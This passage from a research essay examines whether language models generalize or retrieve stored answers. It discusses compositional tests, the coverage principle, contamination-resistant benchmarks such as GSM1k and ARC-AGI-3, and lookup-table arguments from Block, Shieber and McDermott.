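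This test is demanding, and some of its problems arguably need more than the two skills. For example, someone who can find real roots won't necessarily know what to do with a factor that has none. In another case, even after training, the model solved only 22% of the problems for one of the skills, so it could hardly have combined that skill reliably with another.

Not all of the combinations were new to the model, either. Polynomial divisors are a standard textbook topic, and the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had been pretrained on a corpus that outsiders cannot search. This exposure should have made the test easier, which makes the lack of improvement more striking. But the result on combining skills is weak evidence about the strongest current models, because Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024. Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and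 OpenAI's o4-mini, but only on harder versions of single problem types.

### When one fragment can replace another

OMEGA does not explain why training on the parts sometimes carries over to the whole. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) propose a condition that anyone with the training data can check in advance. A model that relies on pattern matching, as they define it, can replace one fragment of an input with another if both gave the same results in the same contexts during training.

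Their main example is a two-hop task, in which the answer t depends on three tokens through a hidden intermediate value b:

b = f₁(x₁, x₂), t = f₂(b, x₃)

Suppose x₁ is a colour, x₂ a number and x₃ a letter. In the training data, "red 3 P" and "blue 7 P" both have the answer "sun", and "red 3 Q" has the answer "moon". The model has never received "blue 7 Q". Since "red 3" and "blue 7" led to the same answer when followed by P, it can swap one for the other and predict "moon". The prediction is right if the two fragments have the same hidden value. One shared answer could be a coincidence, so the researchers treat two fragments as equivalent only if they lead to the same answers in at least k shared contexts.

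The coverage of a training set consists of all inputs reachable from a training example through such swaps. According to the coverage principle, if a model can generalize only by swapping, the training data do not determine the answer to any input outside the coverage. Shalizi describes how language models treat different-looking contexts as similar. Coverage makes this part of the retrieval view precise by specifying when the training data justify treating two contexts as similar.

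In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, a later version of the work, Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this with small models trained from scratch. Both functions were random tables over 50 tokens, so the tables themselves contained no pattern to learn. With 10,000 training examples, the models learned new combinations sooner and better when more shared surroundings supported the swap. For combinations outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, 2%, even after 50,000 passes through the data.

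Chang and colleagues also prove how much data the two-hop task requires. With n tokens, and ignoring slowly growing factors, the number of training examples has to grow like

n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

The exponent follows from a rough count. There are n² fragments (x₁, x₂) and n hidden values, so each fragment shares its value with about n others. If each fragment appears with d of the n possible third tokens, two fragments have about d²/n third tokens in common on average. When this average is small, the chance that they have at least k in common is roughly (d²/n)^k. For a fragment to have at least k in common with one or more of the n others that share its value, n · (d²/n)^k must be about 1, which gives d = n^(0.5 − 0.5/k). Multiplying by the n² fragments gives the formula.

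For k = 2, the exponent is 2.25, and the researchers measured 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens multiplied the required data by almost five. With the same network design, the exponent stayed between 2.13 and 2.28 as the number of parameters grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion, so larger models still needed more examples as the number of tokens increased.

Training a model to write the hidden value before the answer, a simple form of chain of thought, reduced the requirement. In a task with three steps, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and with five steps it was only 1.80. Writing out the hidden values turns one long combination into several short ones, so additional steps increase the exponent only slightly.

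Chain of thought helped less when x₂ affected the answer twice, once through the hidden value and once directly. Two fragments with the same hidden value are then interchangeable only if they also share x₂. Without chain of thought, a model trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations reached 96% accuracy on new ones only after 36,000 passes through the data. With it, models did better but were still less accurate than on the ordinary two-hop task. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why language models struggle with planning, where an early move can affect the outcome in several ways. If so, the strongest recent models can get around this difficulty, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of Corrêa and colleagues' disguised planning problems.

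Swapping is not the only way to generalize. Someone who knows that the order of two numbers doesn't matter in addition can work out 7 + 5 from 5 + 7 without any shared surroundings. Someone who has learned an operation in one step of a problem can reuse it in another. Chang and colleagues used random tables to exclude such shortcuts, which are common in language and mathematics. A correct answer outside the coverage is therefore evidence that a model has learned a regularity of this kind, unless the answer was a lucky guess.

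Correct answers inside the coverage don't have to come from stored answers either. When the two-hop models succeeded, they represented fragments with the same hidden value in similar ways, although that value never appeared in their training data. The models had formed an internal representation of the value, and further tests indicated that they used that representation to answer.

Nobody can yet apply the principle directly to a language model's whole corpus, because it requires a complete list of training inputs, all of the same length and each with a single correct answer. Ordinary text meets none of these conditions. There is therefore no definite answer to whether a contract written in limericks lies within the coverage of the web.

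## Tests built to be new

Researchers can design a test so that some kinds of overlap with the training corpus are impossible or unlikely, instead of searching the corpus for overlap. They can alter a familiar task, write new problems, keep the problems secret, choose problems nobody has solved, or control the training corpus from the start. Each design rules out a different kind of overlap, but none makes a test new in every sense.

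### Familiar tasks with altered rules

In decimal notation, 35 + 46 is 81. In base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8, the same sum is 82, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over. Recalling the decimal answer gives the wrong result here, but a person who knows how carrying works can get the right one by carrying at nine instead of ten.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to 11 tasks. In one, a model had to work with "ThonPy", an invented language identical to Python except that it numbers list positions from 1 instead of 0. In another, it had to judge whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops swapped starting squares. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 all did substantially worse under the altered rules on most tasks. When GPT-3.5 wrote programs to draw objects, 99% of the programs for upright objects were valid, compared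 with 62% of those for upside-down objects.

A model could fail such a test because it misunderstood the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added an easier question for each task, such as which number comes after a given number in base 9. GPT-4 usually answered these questions correctly, so misunderstanding doesn't explain most of its drop in accuracy. It may explain more of the drop for other models. Accuracy in arithmetic sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but the models did not always pass the check in those cases.

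The altered rules were unusual but not absent from training, and Wu and colleagues explicitly don't claim they were absent. All the models added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 placed chords best in drop D, which is popular. This looks like the effect of word frequency that Razeghi and colleagues found in arithmetic, but with the frequency of whole procedures instead of words.

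Most scores under altered rules were still above chance, and models that did well on an ordinary task tended to do well on its altered version. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can occur together. Their results for longer numbers support this. As the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases, which suggests that memory helped it more in base 10.

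An altered task may also be harder in itself. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and a musician naming a melody's notes in an unusual key may first recall them in the usual key and then convert them. Wu and colleagues expect that people would also do worse under time pressure but could succeed with enough time, though they did not test this. The models they tested all came before reasoning models, so they had little opportunity to work slowly. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap, but much of it remained in bases 9, 11 and 16.

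Models from early 2023 showed these drops. The closest comparison with models from 2025 and 2026 is Corrêa and colleagues' test with disguised planning problems, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer problems when they were disguised. That test changed the names in the problems but not the rules, so it doesn't show whether current models would still add better in base 16 than in base 11.

### Familiar problems with new numbers

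A milder alteration keeps the rules and changes the details. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates with slots for names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models. The solution steps stayed the same, so a model that solved the original by working through these steps should have been able to solve the new versions.

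The researchers also made harder versions. Some added one or two clauses, such as a further discount, and others added an irrelevant remark. In one of the latter, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but both OpenAI's o1-mini and the much smaller Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

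The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0 | 74.0 | 35.5 | 20.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

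Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that language models try to reproduce solution steps from their training data rather than reason logically. The second column of scores most directly tests whether the models recalled the original problems. Those scores fell only modestly for the small models and almost not at all for GPT-4o. Adding clauses lowered most scores much more, but it also makes a problem longer and harder for anyone.

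The irrelevant remarks are the best evidence for the researchers' view, because ignoring a remark takes no calculation. Most of the models they tested did no better even when shown eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem, all without the remark. School problems rarely contain a useless number, so a model trained on them can learn to use every number, which is a shortcut of the kind Shalizi describes. But some of the remarks are badly phrased. One problem asks how much more the loaves in a purchase cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably think the donation is supposed to matter.

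The drops in the second column are less certain than they look. Each model's score on the originals comes from only 100 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and used a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only 8 showed a significant change, even without a correction for testing multiple models.

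Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly. When Długosz and colleagues adjusted for this, the change in performance was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For Phi-2, it disappeared when the model wrote a short program for a computer to do the calculation, so its problem seems to have been arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the researchers found no explanation other than reliance on learned patterns, but the drop appeared only with the original form of prompt.

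Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions of an earlier critique, though they don't share those assumptions. A result that isn't significant can still reflect a real effect, and they point out that 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals than one would expect from their scores on the new versions. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those problems were slightly easier, for example because their numbers are smaller, nearly every model would do better on them, whether or not it had been trained on them.

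Some entries in the original results look like copying errors. Llama 3 8B scored 61% on the original problems before instruction training and 74% after it, but both versions are listed with 74.6% on the new problems and the same margin. Długosz and colleagues' reanalysis covers only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so it is no guide to current models.

### Freshly written problems in an old format

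Changing the numbers leaves the original problem recognizable. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. The writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and were not allowed to paraphrase them or use a language model. The researchers kept the resulting test, GSM1k, private.

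A lower score on the new set could mean that its problems were harder, so the researchers matched the two sets by the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. They also asked people to pick the one GSM1k problem from a set of five. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new problems were no harder and perhaps slightly easier.

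The table shows accuracy in percent and the gap between the two sets in percentage points. The last column gives the gap with a different prompt, whose worked examples did not come from GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap | Gap with other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
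| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4 | 90.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both sets, while several small models did clearly worse on the new one. Differences of two or three points mean little, because the gap for a model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The prompt also matters a lot for some models. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 3 points higher on GSM1k than on the older set with the first prompt, and 6 points lower with the second.

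Copies of GSM8K's test problems in the training data could explain the gaps. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how much probability each model assigned to the text of those problems. Models that assigned more tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd has one of the largest gaps, although it assigns the problems a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its synthetic training data, which graded individual solution steps, conveyed the right reasoning for the problems without containing them. The Llemma models have hardly any gap, although their open training corpus contains a few GSM8K problems.

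Even the models with large gaps solved many new problems. Phi-2 got half of GSM1k right, which it could not have done by recalling answers. But the problems are new only in a limited sense. One is to calculate the yearly cost for a guitarist who breaks three $3 strings a week. A large corpus almost certainly contains the same calculation about something other than guitar strings, which would make the GSM1k problem a semantic duplicate under Spiesberger and colleagues' broad definition. GSM1k therefore tests whether a model can apply a familiar method to a new story, not whether it can find an unfamiliar method.

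Once a test is public, nobody can assume that it is new to models trained afterwards. Zhang and colleagues had to send the problems to the companies that run the closed models, and they promised to publish the whole set by June 2025. GPT-4o also already scores 93% on this test, which leaves little room to compare stronger models.

### Hidden games without instructions

Chollet's ARC tests aim for a stronger kind of novelty, in which the rules themselves are unfamiliar. The first two versions show a few pairs of coloured grids and ask for the rule that turns one into the other. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of all three versions, scores on the first stayed below 20% until 2024. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% in a test by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. Part of the reason for such progress, according to *ARC-AGI-3*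 (2026), the paper that introduced the third version, is that even a carefully built set of fixed puzzles can become open to overfitting as training data increasingly targets it.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. A player has to try out actions and work out both the rules and the goal. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a preview with six games, three public ones for development and three private ones for the ranking. Each game had eight to ten levels, and every level added something new to the rules.

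A program that isn't penalized for each action could make progress by trying everything. The preview's limits allowed up to 96,000 actions in a single game. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes plans for hundreds of new environments in the full version. It also describes a scoring method that compares how many actions AI systems and people need, so a score depends on more than the percentage of games completed.

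People can solve all the environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best model when the benchmark was released in March 2026 was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%. That figure comes from an April revision of the paper; the first version gave the best score as 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

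The 62.7% score is for the foundation's standard harness, the program that passes the state of the game to a model and carries out the actions it chooses. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score to compare the model with others. Because the same model got both scores, it may have failed on the standard harness because it lost track of what it had already tried, not because it couldn't work out the rules.

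It is unknown how much of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% comes from practice. Keeping the private games secret prevents a model from memorizing them, provided they don't leak when the organisers send them to a company's servers. But a developer can still train a model on the public games or on thousands of imitations. Such training could teach the model to test every action once, to watch for small changes on the grid and to expect each level to build on the last. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would call this training on the test task.

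These habits would help in every game, but a model would still have to discover a private game's rules while playing. A score of 62.7% implies that it often does so reasonably efficiently. The score is therefore good evidence that the model is not recalling particular solutions. It is weaker evidence that the model could learn the rules of any unfamiliar environment, because the gains could be what Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization. One could check this by giving several models equal practice on the public games and then testing them on interactive tasks in a different format.

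### Problems nobody has solved

If nobody has solved a problem, no document in a training corpus can contain the solution, but it is hard to establish that nobody has. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, objected that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had retrieved published papers that already contained the solutions, which was useful because Bloom had missed those papers.

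The First Proof exercise of February 2026 avoided this problem in part. Eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. They had already proved the answers but had not published the proofs, which they kept encrypted for about a week. This ensured that no model had been trained on their proofs, but someone else could have proved something very similar. In the organisers' own trials, publicly available models produced correct proofs for only two questions, and one of the two turned out to have a nearly identical proof in the literature. An old web page contained a sketch of a proof for another question, but the models failed to complete it.

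Companies reported better results with their own systems. OpenAI first thought that six of its ten proofs were probably correct, then withdrew one of them after mathematicians examined it. Checking a research proof can take experts days. To judge whether its method is new, they also have to compare it with everything similar that they know, and they may disagree about whether an argument is new or adapted from a known one.

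Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set is a more systematic test, with a fixed list of 68 problems. AI solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget. With a fixed list, readers can see how many problems a system failed to solve, which people rarely report when they announce a solution. Mathematicians had not solved these problems either, so the 66 failures are not evidence that the models only retrieve. The failures also don't show what a system could do with a larger budget.

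A genuine solution to an open problem rules out recall of the answer, which is more than a school mathematics test can establish. It doesn't rule out Chollet's version of retrieval, because many open problems have received little attention and some may need only known techniques. However, finding the right combination of known techniques is also much of what mathematicians do.

### Training corpora with known gaps

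In all the designs so far, researchers choose the test after someone else has trained the model. If they train the model themselves, they can decide what it never encounters. Misra and Mahowald (2024) did this with a corpus of about 100 million words, in the experiment mentioned earlier in connection with influence functions. They studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because English normally doesn't allow "a" before a plural such as "days". The model they trained without the construction still preferred correct examples to scrambled ones such as "a five beautiful days" more often than chance.

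They then also removed related expressions, such as "a few days", and the models became worse at the construction. This result is more informative than the first because it shows that the ability came partly from more common phrases. Searching an existing corpus could not establish this, because a search can find related text but can't show how a model would perform if trained without it.

For *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) generated the entire training corpus themselves. A small network learned to transform strings of letters with two operations. One replaced each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, and the other rotated the string by a number of positions. For example, shifting each letter of "ABCD" by 13 places gives "NOPQ", and rotating that by one position gives "OPQN". The network wrote out the intermediate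 string before the answer.

When the test used the same pair of operations as the training data, all answers were correct. When the researchers trained the network on the other three ordered pairs and tested it on the first operation applied twice, only 0.01% of answers were correct. The training data had included this operation as both a first and a second step, so only the combination was new. The network also failed on strings slightly longer or shorter than those in training. A little further training on the new cases largely fixed the failures. Zhao and colleagues conclude that written-out reasoning works only near the training distribution.

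This conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Training on only three combinations does little to make a network learn the two operations as separate parts. Moisio and colleagues found that the diversity of training examples strongly affects whether Transformers can handle new combinations, and a web corpus is far more diverse than three pairs of letter operations. The experiment does show that correct intermediate steps on familiar cases do not prove that a network has learned a general procedure.

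Both experiments were small, which limits what they can show. Misra and Mahowald's corpus is less than a ten-thousandth the size of Olmo 3's, and Zhao and colleagues' main network was far smaller than any practical language model. Repeating the deletion experiment with a leading model would mean paying to train it again for every deletion, and finding everything related to the deleted material would be much harder in trillions of tokens. Researchers therefore know less about what is absent from the training data of the models people argue about than they do for much less capable models.

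The following table compares the five designs.

| Design | What is absent from training | What may still be present |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tasks | Usually the particular altered problem and its answer | The original problem, its method and other uses of the altered rule, such as arithmetic in base 16 |
| Freshly written problems | The exact problems, for models trained before their release | The same calculations in other stories, and much practice in the same format |
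| Hidden games | The rules and solutions of the private games, if they don't leak | The public games, imitations of them and general strategies for exploring |
| Unsolved problems | A complete solution, if nobody has overlooked one | Every method the solution needs, and proofs of closely related results |
| Controlled training | Whatever the researchers deleted or never generated | Related patterns and, after deletions, examples that the filter missed |

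## The argument from unbounded generalization to internal structure

A test score records which answers a model gave. To conclude that some structure inside the model produces its answers, one also has to rule out that the model looked them up. Philosophers argued about this step decades before language models existed, using an imaginary machine that looks up every answer.

### A machine that stores every conversation

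In the Turing Test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to work out which is which. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would pass this test without any intelligence. English has a finite number of words, so people can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. A team of programmers lists every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible, for example by working out what a particular person, Aunt Bertha, would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence from one of them.

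Block's machine could reply sensibly to anything for an hour, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. Shieber (2006) notes in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar machine in 1956. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, disputes his conclusion and holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

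Block knew that the list would be impossibly long. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, a figure he calls arbitrary, an hour's conversation of 100 sentences could go 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was refuting a definition of intelligence, and a definition has to hold in every conceivable case. That is reasonable for his purpose, but it doesn't support the suspicion that an actual language model is such a list, because an actual model has to fit on physical hardware.

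### How much conversation a list could cover

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) accepts that the machine is logically possible but argues that a real Turing Test would expose it. He infers a general ability from a sample of conversations, then infers how much storage a list would need to have that ability.

Suppose a machine can handle at most half of all possible sequences of questions. The chance that it handles more than three quarters of k randomly chosen sequences is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine that handles more than three quarters of a large random sample can therefore almost certainly handle more than half of all possible sequences, including ones that nobody tried.

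The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Shieber uses an estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character, or five bits per word, so each additional word multiplies the number of typical texts by 2⁵ = 32. A list of every typical text of w words therefore needs about 2^(5w) entries. He puts the storage capacity of the universe at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits, a limit he considers far too generous. Since 10²⁰⁰ is about 2⁶⁶⁴, a list that filled the universe could cover texts of only up to roughly 130 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even with a capacity of 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would be about 800 words.

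Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, repeats the calculation and gets 36.6 seconds. He then allows for the time signals take to travel to a distant part of the store and back, which lowers the limit to 26.9 seconds. For a store with a radius of one mile and a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds, or about 19 words.

We can apply the same calculation to a language model. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, they could hold 2.6 × 10¹³ bits, or about 2⁴⁵, so a list of that size could cover typical prompts of up to about nine words. The model's corpus of 33 trillion tokens gives nearly the same limit, because a prompt can start at no more than 33 trillion places in it. People regularly give such models prompts of hundreds of words, so no current model can work from a list of whole prompts.

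This result holds, but only for a machine that needs a separate entry for every sequence of words. A machine that treats "How are you today?" and "How are you doing today?" as the same question needs far fewer entries, and approximate retrieval works by treating similar inputs alike. Shieber claims only to have refuted one argument against the Turing Test, and he leaves open whether passing the test is enough for intelligence.

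### Who fills in the table

Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, examines how such a table could come to exist. Block had suggested that programmers might keep it small by adding "a bag of tricks". McDermott objects that the program would then have to rely mainly on the tricks. Suppose the judge types "My name is Pradeep" and asks for the name later. A pure table needs a separate branch for every possible name. Saving the name in a storage slot would reduce these to one branch, but the program would no longer be a pure table. He estimates that the complete table for an hour's conversation would have about 10^17,500 entries, and he says nobody had a realistic proposal for shrinking it without serious research on language and knowledge. If he is right, any system of practical size that passes the test must contain much more than a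 table.

He also argues that actors could not write the replies in advance, because the table would then only transmit their thinking with a delay. An actor could first answer the judge live. A team of actors could then prepare replies to every possible message one turn ahead, then two turns ahead, and so on until they had recorded the whole hour. The actors would still be the source of the replies at every step.

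McDermott therefore proposes a different origin for the table. If a computer program could model a person's thinking, which he regards as an open possibility, an automatic procedure could turn that program into a table step by step. Compilers, which prepare other programs to run, already do something similar when they replace a loop with a written-out sequence of instructions. Each step leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, and he sees no step at which intelligence would disappear, so the finished table could be as intelligent as the original program.

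This argument has a weakness, because the procedure has to work out what the original program would reply in order to fill in an entry. One could therefore say that the program did the thinking in advance, as the actors did, and that the table merely transmits the results. But the question of where the thinking took place also arises for language models. People worked out many of the answers in a training corpus, and if a model retrieves one, the reasoning behind it happened elsewhere. The dispute is about whether any of that reasoning happens in the model.

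### The premises for language models

Applied to language models, the argument runs as follows:

1. The model answers the tested inputs correctly.
2. The inputs come from a range that contains far more inputs than the model could have stored with their answers.
3. The tested inputs represent the range, so the model would also answer most of the others correctly.
4. Therefore, something more compact than a list of inputs and answers produces the model's answers.

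Yu and colleagues make a similar argument. They infer that GPT-4 must have combined skills in ways absent from its training corpus, based on the number and rarity of possible combinations. They also choose the combinations at random, which supports the third premise. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas use a less formal version of the argument when they reject the comparison with databases.

Even if all its premises are true, the argument shows only that a language model doesn't work from a list. The model still might not reason or understand anything. Block describes another machine, which imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. It solves the same equations over and over, so it doesn't need a longer list for a longer conversation, but Block doubts that it is intelligent.

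The argument's first premise requires the answers to come from the model itself. Block describes a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Similarly, when a model sends a multiplication problem to a calculator program, the structure that produces the correct answer is in the calculator. A test for internal structure should therefore exclude such tools, as Corrêa and colleagues did in their planning test.

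### Ranges that would fit in storage

People easily misjudge how large a range must be before listing all the answers becomes impossible. There are 90,000 five-digit numbers, so there are 90,000² = 8.1 billion products of two five-digit numbers, counting both orders. Each product has at most ten digits and fits in about 33 bits, so a table of them all would take up about 34 gigabytes. A model with 32 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 64 gigabytes. Written out as text, at a dozen tokens per product, the table would be about 100 billion tokens long, or 0.3% of DeepSeek-V4's corpus.

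Any model is very unlikely to have learned this table, but the number of products doesn't rule it out. With ten-digit numbers, there are 8.1 × 10¹⁹ products, more than two million for every token in that corpus, so a model could not have learned a table of them.

The same problem arises in planning. There are only 501 ways to arrange five blocks in stacks, which gives about 250,000 pairs of a starting arrangement and a different goal. A phone could store a plan for every pair. With 20 blocks, a single stack alone allows 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Success on Corrêa and colleagues' larger problems can therefore support the second premise, unlike success on problems with at most five blocks, such as PlanBench's.

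A range of inputs can also be small enough to store but mostly absent from the training corpus. A stored list of answers is then an unlikely explanation, because the model never had most of the answers to store. Researchers have to search the corpus to establish this, and for most leading models they can't.

### From a sample to the whole range

Suppose researchers draw 1,000 pairs of five-digit numbers at random, and a model multiplies all of them correctly. If the model were wrong on a share p of all 8.1 billion products, the chance of 1,000 correct answers in a row would be

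(1 − p)^1000

If the model's error rate were 0.3%, the probability of 1,000 correct answers out of 1,000 would be about 5%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate over the whole range is below about 0.3%. The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the range, so 1,000 correct products of ten-digit numbers would give the same bound for ten-digit numbers.

A list would have to contain nearly all 8.1 billion products to do this well. A list of 10 million would cover, on average, only about one of the 1,000 questions.

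The bound still allows 24 million wrong answers, and these could all be on one kind of question. For example, only 90,000 of the products multiply a number by itself. A model that failed only on these, but on every one of them, would still have a 99% chance of answering all 1,000 questions correctly. Random questions are therefore a poor way to find rare weaknesses. Shieber notes that a judge can choose each new question based on earlier answers, which can expose a weakness much faster.

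Benchmarks rarely allow this kind of calculation. The products of two five-digit numbers form a definite range, but nobody can list all school mathematics problems or say how likely each one should be to appear in a test. Benchmark creators write or collect questions that seem suitable, so the bound has no defined range to apply to. Tests that generate problems from explicit rules are better in this respect, but they are often small. If a model solved all of 45 randomly generated problems, the same calculation would only put its error rate below about 6%.

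Anyone who reads a published score also has to trust that the questions were a fair sample. Shieber compares the Turing Test to an interactive proof, a procedure from computer science in which one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions. Only the questioner knows that the questions were unpredictable, so a transcript doesn't convince a third person. His example is the "cooked demo", in which someone asks a program only about subjects it handles well. A benchmark score raises the same concern if the developers knew the questions or chose which results to publish.

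### Why a low loss is not enough

The loss on held-out text covers an enormous variety of inputs, but using it does not avoid the problem of sampling, because it weights each input by its probability in the training distribution. Prompts with a probability of zero contribute nothing to the loss, so even unlimited training data would not determine how a model completes them. The three models that Reizinger and colleagues trained, for example, had the same loss but completed rule-breaking prompts differently.

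Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for inputs that are rare but possible. This matters for language models because almost any sentence has some probability of occurring on the web. The result concerns in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start with an idealized model that has this ability and swap the probabilities of the two most likely answers after certain long prompts. The altered model assigns the highest probability to a wrong answer on those prompts. But longer prompts are less likely to occur, so the overall difference between the two models can be arbitrarily small.

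Rare inputs have little effect on a model's average loss. If one text in a billion contains a long multiplication, and the model's loss on each of these texts is 10 units higher than it should be, its average loss per text rises by only 0.00000001. A low loss on web text is therefore no evidence that a model can multiply long numbers, so researchers have to test multiplication directly.

The experiment with rule-breaking prompts also gives some positive evidence of structure. The ordinary model often kept the numbers of a's and b's equal, even though the loss did not reward this. An untrained network never did, so the model had evidently acquired something in training that sometimes preserved the rule even on prompts the training data did not cover. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive biases, the tendencies of a network's design and training procedure to favour some solutions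 over others.

### Correct answers where close examples mislead

Even a perfect score on a random sample from an enormous range doesn't rule out retrieval. A nearest-neighbour rule finds the stored example closest to a new input and returns that example's answer, so it can handle unlimited inputs. With two stored examples, 1 labelled "positive" and −1 labelled "negative", it correctly classifies every number except 0. It meets all the premises of the argument, and its two examples are indeed more compact than a list of all numbers.

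To exclude such a rule, researchers need inputs whose closest examples have a different answer. If the task is to tell even numbers from odd ones, for example, the two whole numbers nearest to an input always have the opposite label. A model that still answers correctly can't be copying the nearest number's label.

Blending stored answers works for some tasks but not others. Suppose a system has stored the answers for the pairs (12,000, 30,000) and (14,000, 32,000), and now has to answer for (13,000, 31,000), which is halfway between them.

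| Operation | First stored answer | Second stored answer | Average | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 42,000 | 46,000 | 44,000 | 44,000 |
| Multiplication | 360,000,000 | 448,000,000 | 404,000,000 | 403,000,000 |

For addition, the average is always exact, because any weights that combine the stored pairs into the new pair also combine the stored sums into the new sum. A model could therefore get sums right by blending stored answers. For multiplication, the average in this example is too high by one million.

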